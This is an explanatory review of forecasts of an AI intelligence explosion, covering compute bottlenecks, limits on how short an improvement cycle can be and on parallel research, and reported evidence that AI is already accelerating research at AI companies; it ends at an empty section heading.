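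The companies hold better data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Tadepalli calculates that knowing just the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

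## Would a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

The estimates of r all come from years when companies kept buying more chips. In a software explosion, the number of automated researchers multiplies while the stock of chips stays fixed. These researchers could propose new algorithms very quickly, but much of AI research is trial and error, and testing an algorithm means training a model with it, which takes chips. If a company has a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each can run only a hundredth as many experiments. Once they have used up the easy ideas, each further gain also takes more experiments. Progress might therefore speed up at first and then slow down.

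Researchers can partly make up for scarce experiments by choosing them more carefully. How much they can make up depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute.

### A ceiling on the pace

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson states the objection with a standard economic formula, the constant-elasticity production function. If labour and compute have equal weights, it is

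pace = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute, L is research labour, and the pace is the speed of software progress, all measured relative to today. The elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ), so when ρ (rho) is negative, σ is below 1 and the two inputs are complements.

Suppose C stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −1, unlimited labour can at most double the pace. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

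| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Epoch AI had argued that a shortage of compute would end a software explosion early. It cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that progress could speed up at most about sixfold. Davidson was told of other economic estimates, which range from ρ = −1.2 to ρ = −0.15 and imply ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times.

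Even at the ceiling, progress slows over time because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose software has been doubling in efficiency every six months and β is 0.5, as in the earlier example. With unlimited labour and a ceiling of 32, the first doubling takes about six days, and each later one takes 41% longer than the last. The first five doublings take about two months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. The first ten take 14 months, and the next one takes six months again. With a ceiling of 2, progress slows to the old pace after only two doublings, which take seven months. Neither case leads to a singularity, but the case with a ceiling of 32 would still be an intelligence explosion.

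### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They first work out what a self-sustaining software explosion would require on a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, so the usual condition that r is above 1 is enough.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight must be greater than β. Davidson and Houlden's simulation uses this case.
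- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

The last condition is implausible, because a fixed team of humans would then make faster and faster progress without any AI.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix, which implies that a company should increase its research compute per employee by σ percent if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

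One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, counts raw compute and gives 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes. The other counts experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs and gives −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

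An example with invented numbers shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, the largest training runs become four times as big, and the company quadruples its research compute per employee. The company responded to the halved price by using four times as much raw compute per employee, which implies a σ of 2. But a large experiment now takes four times as much compute, so it costs twice as much. The company still runs the same number of large experiments per employee, which implies a σ of 0.

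So the effect of a compute shortage depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, a company can keep learning with a fixed stock of chips.

The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the figures for research compute are largely assumed. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of their second equation, which helps explain why the equation fits so well and probably pushes the estimate towards zero.

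The first result is also fragile. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. But with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would still allow progress to become about 300 times as fast. For forecasting the first years of an explosion, whether σ is 0.89 or 0.5 matters much more than whether it is slightly above or below 1.

### Davidson's reasons to expect a high ceiling

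Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck, but thinks estimates from the rest of the economy exaggerate how severe it would be. Those estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. A software explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula behind the estimates over such a range.

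Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, σ is closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually invent production methods that suit whatever they have in abundance, as Charles Jones has suggested. Davidson expects fast-thinking AIs to reorganise research in this way within days or weeks. But they might still have to test the new methods on the same scarce chips, so this could take longer than he expects.

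The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times faster with no extra chips, which is already about the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they do address the effect of better researchers rather than more of them.

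If ρ were −0.4, even trillions of perfect researchers could not make progress six times as fast as today. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, because researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every layer of the software. A washing machine factory has fewer such opportunities. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

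He understates the difference between values in this range when he suggests that they give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. With 1,000 times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0, though either would be a dramatic acceleration.

Davidson's most direct reply is that researchers need experiments, and better software reduces the compute each one needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help if the experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. But Davidson notes that over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed down.

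### Innovations that only work at scale

Epoch AI's later review of software progress, by Anson Ho, gives a reason to doubt this reply. Some inventions save much more compute in large models than in small ones, as the comparison of the Transformer with the LSTM showed. This creates two problems for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

Researchers limited to small experiments might fail to recognise a good idea. A method that is slightly worse than its rival in a small model could be much better in a large one, and the reverse also happens. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas succeed in small tests and then disappoint at full scale. Researchers can test a method at several sizes and extrapolate the trend, but they still need experiments large enough to reveal it. Training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of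 time with GPT-2, so small experiments might have led researchers to abandon the idea.

The company would also benefit less from ideas it already has, because their value would stop rising once training runs stopped growing. This weakens Davidson's historical argument. Large experiments became scarcer during that decade, but the largest runs kept growing, so the record doesn't show what happens when both are fixed.

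However, a fixed stock of chips would limit the size of the largest training runs. The number of large experiments a company could run would then stop falling, and the company could even run more of them by training smaller models for a while. Assuming that training runs would keep growing therefore overstates how severe the chip shortage would be.

Ho sees two main ways round the problem. Automated researchers could find inventions that work equally well at every size, or better ones whose advantage grows very quickly with size. He suspects both are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. Better training data is a third possibility.

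Davidson and Ho disagree more about the argument than about the likely outcome. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year, despite the bottlenecks. Ho's estimate for a similar event, about 15%, is within that range.

METR's economists are similarly undecided. In METR's note on self-improving AI, they list shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR has seen no bottleneck at Anthropic so far. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

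### Automated researchers need chips too

Automated researchers also need compute to run. Tadepalli's model covers only this inference compute and separates two ways AI can improve. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research each chip produces on those tasks. Improvement at a task AI could already do counts as efficiency.

If the stock of chips is fixed, greater capability spreads the existing automated researchers over more tasks, and only greater efficiency increases their number. But efficiency alone isn't enough to sustain the acceleration either, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't, and their pace limits progress.

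The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a company with 1,000 human researchers, using an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks. It expresses the company's research output as the number of human researchers needed to produce the same amount without AI.

| | Chips can run 4,000 automated researchers | Chips can run 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 3,400 | 5,100 |
| AI can do 95% of tasks | 5,000 | 40,000 |

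Research rises by about half if only capability or only efficiency improves, but almost twelvefold if both do. With chips for 4,000 automated researchers, the company can do at most as much research as 5,000 people would. It reaches that limit once AI can do 80% of tasks, and further gains in capability add nothing until efficiency improves.

Tadepalli then estimates whether each kind of improvement has been fast enough for an explosion. For efficiency, the estimate is the r of 1.07 given earlier, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023 to 2025. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work left to people. The returns for capability are 3.45 when only the share of this progress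 that came from software is counted, also above the threshold of 1.

The range for capability is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate also assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. If people remain necessary for short but difficult decisions, such as which idea to pursue, the estimate is too high. The model leaves out experiments, so its results describe what would happen if experiment compute were never a constraint.

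Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accounts for experiments with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Four times as much labour makes progress about 2.1 times as fast, but four times as much of both makes it four times as fast. A company whose researchers get more done with AI therefore has a strong reason to buy them more compute. METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is less than half if the company increased its research compute in proportion to AI's help. That increase is inferred from the company's incentives, but the calculation shows how easily growth in compute can be mistaken for the effect of AI labour.

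### How much compute Anthropic uses

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), credits algorithms with most of the recent progress and also provides rare evidence on compute from inside a leading company. According to the article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had usually been too high.

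*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports the company's clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" allows for the largest models having used more.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, training runs would have grown from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 operations in 2020 to between 1.3 × 10^27 and 4.9 × 10^27 in 2026. Most of Anthropic's models used less than a tenth of that. Anyone who judged Anthropic's progress by the size of its training runs would have underestimated it.

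Kaplan's figures show that AI can advance without much larger training runs, which seems to support the software view, but they don't show that it can advance without more compute for research. Kaplan also says that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so a company could keep its training runs small and still depend on a rapidly growing supply of chips to discover how to make those runs efficient.

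IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He also calls compute an important foundation for research.

The missing figures are how much of the company's compute goes to experiments and how fast that amount is growing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures that the company has begun to report, including how it allocates compute. With several years of such figures from more than one company, researchers could repeat Whitfill and Wu's analysis without assuming a constant ratio.

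### How fast compute can grow

Holding the stock of chips fixed isolates the effect of software, but nobody expects the supply of chips to stop growing. More chips raise the ceiling on the pace. In the production function above, doubling both inputs doubles the pace, so doubling experiment compute also doubles the ceiling.

Chip supply was still growing quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power of these shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, one quarter's shipments could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. Many users share these chips, but a training run of that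 size is small compared with the total supply.

One supplier's best quarter is weak evidence of long-run growth, and chips also need data centres, electricity and money. Cost alone probably rules out many more years of four- to fivefold growth in training compute. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, spending on the largest run has to grow three- to fourfold a year. A $1 billion run today would be followed five years later by one costing $250 billion to $800 billion. Cotra's spending limit of 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion. Electricity demand would also multiply unless chips became more energy-efficient at a similar rate, and new power plants take years to build.

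*Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (2025), a METR paper by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, attributes 46% of the growth in AI's time horizon to algorithms and the rest to more training compute. Tadepalli's model uses the 46% as its software share. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would double about every 285 days instead of every 131, so five more doublings would take nearly four years instead of less than two. If training compute grew half as fast, the horizon would double about every 180 days.

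The actual delays could be longer than estimated, because algorithms might improve more slowly if experiments don't grow. They could also be shorter, because Kaplan's account implies that algorithms have recently contributed more than 46% at Anthropic, and because the estimate doesn't include AI speeding up the search for better algorithms.

### What "compute-centric" can still mean

In the forecasts by Cotra and Davidson, the size of the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms, determines what AI can do. That adjustment is now so large that the size of the run alone is a poor guide to what AI can do. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a run of 10^26 operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in Davidson's units. If they have improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the same run is equivalent to 10^32, the level at which Davidson expected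 AI to be able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks. The two results differ by about three orders of magnitude, out of the eight or nine between GPT-3 and that milestone.

A compute-centric forecast can instead follow the total compute available for research, including experiments and automated researchers. How much this total determines the rate of progress depends on σ. If σ is well below 1, automated researchers soon supply all the labour that research can use, and software then improves only as fast as experiment compute allows. In the idea-production equation, the long-run growth rate of software efficiency is r times that of experiment compute. If r = 1 and the number of chips used for experiments triples each year, software efficiency also triples each year, however many AIs work on it. Compute would then limit progress even after full automation, and a singularity would require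 AI to speed up chip production as well.

If σ is close to 1 or higher, compute still affects when AI can take over the research and how fast progress is when it does. After that, a company's progress could accelerate for some time without more chips. Davidson's arguments give reason to think this is more likely than the manufacturing data suggest, at least for the first few orders of magnitude. But they rest mainly on judgments about what very large numbers of researchers could do with few experiments, and no company has yet been in that situation.

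## How quickly can one round of improvement follow another?

Even if compute is plentiful and r is above 1, an AI company's automated researchers would have to finish an improvement and put it to use before it could help them make the next one. A company with ten million of them might also struggle to find useful work for them all at once. Most models of an intelligence explosion leave out both problems, so they can predict a singularity where there would only be fast growth.

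### Ord's theorem

The idea-production equation treats progress as continuous, so research gets slightly faster as soon as software gets slightly better. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, objects that AI improves in steps. He compares this to the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Such steps are often too short for people to hear, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but a round of AI improvement can take months.

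Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. He proves that progress made in rounds has a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- The round times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
- The gains from the rounds add up without bound.

If the times taken by successive rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and because each adds a finite gain, capability is still finite on that date. If the times add up to a finite total, such as four years, infinitely many rounds finish within that period. Capability then passes every level by the end of it, unless the gains shrink so quickly that their total stays below some ceiling.

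A singularity doesn't require the gains from each round of improvement to grow. A curve gets steeper if each step rises further or takes less time, but only shortening the steps can make it vertical. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second case has a singularity. Its infinitely many rounds take a total of about 101 years, and capability grows without limit in that time, whereas the total time in the first case, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, is infinite.

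However, if capability starts at 1, it passes 10^600 in just over two years in the first case, but is still below 500 after 99 years in the case with the singularity. Knowing whether a curve has a singularity therefore doesn't help much in predicting how fast it rises in any period that people care about.

### Solomonoff's example

Ord retells a simple explosion of this kind that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose AIs take over the research that keeps it going. Each time chips become twice as fast, the AIs think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year. The total time approaches four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

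Hans Moravec later found that the total time can stay finite even with a much weaker speed-up. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1, 0.67 years and so on, and the total grows without limit.

Now suppose no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to start making a new chip. The first four doublings happen on the same dates as before, but each later one takes three months.

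| Years from the start | Computing speed, no minimum | Computing speed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times the original | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 10 | – | 540 million times |

With a minimum of three months per round, growth settles at 16-fold a year and capability never becomes infinite. It would stay finite even if each round brought larger gains. For example, if capability started at 2 and each three-month round squared it, it would reach 65,536 after one year and about 10^77 after two.

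### Faster than exponential, but finite

Growth that outpaces every exponential always ends in a singularity in the usual continuous equation, but usually doesn't in Ord's version, where a singularity would require round times to fall towards zero. In his example, a capability measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure rises about 310-fold in the first year and 260,000-fold in the second, without reaching a singularity. Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to conclude that a singularity lies ahead. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues that reaches a singularity within six years depends on treating the feedback as continuous.

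Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay to the idea-production equation. Their automated researchers run on software from some months earlier, while the difficulty of research depends on the newest software. With the values of λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, the equation reaches infinity in about a year and a half if there is no delay, but never does with any fixed delay, however large r is. Even so, with a three-month delay, the number of orders of magnitude gained eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that had improved a thousandfold would reach a total improvement of a millionfold about six months later, and a trillionfold about six months after that.

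Ord expects real limits to appear in stages. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth could become exponential again at a much higher rate, until AI approaches some limit on its abilities and levels off. A singular curve would stop fitting once rounds reached their minimum length, possibly long before AI ran out of room to improve.

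An AI could also have an infinite time horizon without having infinite ability. Its time horizon would be infinite if it completed every kind of task in METR's tests, at any length, without fail. It might still be uncreative or slow to learn, and another AI might do the same tasks with far less compute.

### How short can a round get?

The length of a round depends on what AI is improving. In seconds, an AI can rewrite the program that lets it use tools. A better training method takes months to produce benefits, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

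Very short rounds probably can't sustain an explosion by themselves. Ord doubts that an AI could keep improving for long by redesigning its tools without changing the underlying model. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. If two necessary computations use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, total efficiency only doubles. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

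Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, citing a July 2025 analysis by Emberson and Edelman. Emberson and Edelman expected the longest runs to stop getting longer by around 2027. A full round of improvement may take longer than the training run, because researchers also have to design and test the model.

Companies could shorten training runs by using more chips. A run of 10^26 operations, for example, would take about a month on 100,000 Nvidia H100s at 40% of their maximum speed, and about three days on a million. The second figure assumes that a company can split the run across ten times as many chips without losing efficiency. Splitting a run gets harder as the number of chips grows, because each step of training starts from the result of the previous one.

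More efficient training also shortens each round, but only gradually. Davidson earlier estimated that retraining would delay an explosion by months, and his estimate allows training runs to keep getting shorter without limit. In his median case, software has to double six times for the length of a run to halve. At that rate, a three-month run would still take about three days after a billionfold improvement in software, which is within the range that he and Houlden consider possible.

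Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times for both the initial training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. These figures would show whether rounds are getting shorter, which benchmark scores alone can't reveal.

### Can millions of researchers work at once?

A second factory making the same robot doubles the number of robots, but a second research team making the same discovery adds almost nothing. The parameter λ in the idea-production equation allows for some of this duplication, but it sets no upper limit on speed. At λ = 0.5, a trillion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast, so software that used to double in efficiency every six months would double every 16 seconds.

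Epoch AI's head of economics finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools could shorten the process. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

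Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". They include anything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that can be used productively with current tools. He thinks the tools have usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the tools did. Automation could reverse that by making researchers abundant, which would leave the tools as the tighter limit.

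What happens then depends on how quickly the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but still fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, progress explodes later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

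The example with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, which gives r = 1.5, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once limits progress from the start, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| Doublings of the useful workforce per doubling of software | Length of each software doubling, relative to the last | Time until the model reaches infinity |
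|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 38 months |
| 3/4 | 0.96 | About 12 years |
| 2/3 | 1 | Never |

So even with r well above 1, a moderate lag in these tools would delay the singularity by more than eight years, and a slightly larger lag would prevent it. Past estimates of r can't rule this out, because they come from periods when companies had at most thousands of researchers.

Trammell gives two reasons why research is hard to divide. First, experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI has advantages over people in this second respect. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately, whereas a new employee may need months of training. The copies also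 presumably won't leave to start a rival company.

Their similarity is also a weakness, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones, because a model is much easier to alter than a brain. Replacing people with AI could therefore greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together. But this would be a one-time increase, and a workforce that kept multiplying could still exceed the new limit.

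Nobody has measured how large the jump would be. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. The results would show the group size beyond which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. The period is fixed because, over a longer one, progress would also slow as the problem got harder, and it would be difficult to separate that slowdown from the effect of duplicated work.

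He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he objects to forecasting it, and especially its date, from r alone.

### The recursive reproduction number

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number of people each infected person infects in an epidemic. It measures how much an improvement in AI helps later research relative to how much harder further progress becomes. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

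Suppose a 1% improvement in AI could make research 2% more productive, but a quarter of that benefit is lost because some of the AI's ideas fail testing or never reach the next model. If the improvement also makes further progress 1% harder, the reproduction number is 2 × 0.75 / 1 = 1.5. With full automation and no such losses, the reproduction number in the idea-production equation is r.

Burtsev's version shows more clearly how cycle length limits the speed of improvement. However much research a company does, each cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year with six-month cycles and about fivefold with three-month cycles. Adding researchers can bring progress closer to this limit, but only shorter cycles or a higher reproduction number can raise it.

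The reproduction number can also differ between a company and the industry. Suppose each of two companies has a number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a number of 1.1. The number can fall below 1 again once researchers have found most of the improvements a particular approach to AI allows, so an acceleration may end without anyone stopping it.

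### What this does to the date

These limits make a literal singularity unlikely, but they still allow a very rapid speed-up. In the example where the continuous model reaches infinity after 38 months, suppose instead that each round doubles software efficiency and takes at least three months. The two models give identical results for the first 19 months. At month 38, software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 80 times if it had kept doubling every six months.

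A minimum round time makes the fastest forecasts harder to believe. At the tenfold pace Chan and colleagues calculate, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If rounds still took three months, each one would have to improve efficiency about a hundredfold. To keep that pace, companies would need much shorter rounds or much larger gains from each.

Burtsev's most extreme scenario shows that large gains within a round are at least mathematically possible. Each improvement takes half a year to begin speeding up research, yet AI goes from broad competence to far greater ability in less than six months. Without feedback, that transition takes 72 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate a rapid transition, so the scenario can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

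Even without a minimum round time, a model can't predict the exact date if progress comes in large steps. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random in a version of the equation with no delay. If each improvement adds 1%, the singularity arrives about 15 to 18 months after the start in 90% of cases. If each one doubles efficiency, the range is 10 to 32 months, even though the forecaster knows λ, β and the starting pace exactly.

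Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he warned that progress could be dangerously fast without one. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

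## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Most models of an intelligence explosion begin when AI takes over all AI research. No company has reached that point, but AI already does part of the work, so some acceleration may be under way. AI companies publish figures on how their staff use AI, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. This evidence points to a real speed-up, but its size and much of its cause are uncertain.

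### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

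Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks, such as speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made this code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results allow a fair comparison between models, but they don't mean that real training runs have become 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

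A team of Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

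Claude is worse at choosing research steps than at carrying them out. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude for a next step without showing it what happened afterwards. A second copy of Claude rated the suggestion above the researcher's own choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20% of the time. Faster coding has also shifted the delay to code review, because people now struggle to review everything Claude writes.

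OpenAI has published figures on its own researchers' use of AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) reads one chart as showing that heavy users' AI consumption doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026. By then a researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of AI a day, probably at list prices. These figures don't measure how much faster the researchers work.

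### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) asks what an eightfold rise in code implies about *labour uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies the work a researcher gets done in a given time.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, research output is then code^0.5 × other work^0.5. Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8 (about 2.8) times the output.

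This answer barely changes with how easily code can substitute for other work. The table shows Kwa's results for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution. All of them assume eight times as much code.

| σ | Code written per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
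| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers move their time to that other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if each hour of coding has become far more productive. The time they save also lets them do more of the other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same eightfold rise.

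All this assumes that a line of code is as useful as before. AI often writes longer code for the same function. In a 2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Staff also build things they would not have bothered to write by hand, and some may simply enjoy working with AI. If the code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has no value, useful code has risen only 2.7-fold and the uplift is about 1.6. Kwa thinks such large corrections are unlikely and estimates an uplift of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

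In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The trial is weak evidence about present productivity, because the tools were much weaker than today's. METR could not simply repeat it later, because by then developers were too reluctant to work without AI.

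In its account of a 2026 survey on AI use, METR (2026) considers the most serious problem with such surveys to be that people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and question framing of Anthropic's staff survey when it reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the fourfold figure for similar reasons, and asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. Anthropic itself expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below fourfold.

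Even a correct figure for labour uplift would overstate the effect on AI progress, because research also needs compute. Under Greenblatt's formula for combining labour and compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 makes it twice as fast. This helps explain how Anthropic could report eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 while stating in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace.

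### METR's assessment of Anthropic

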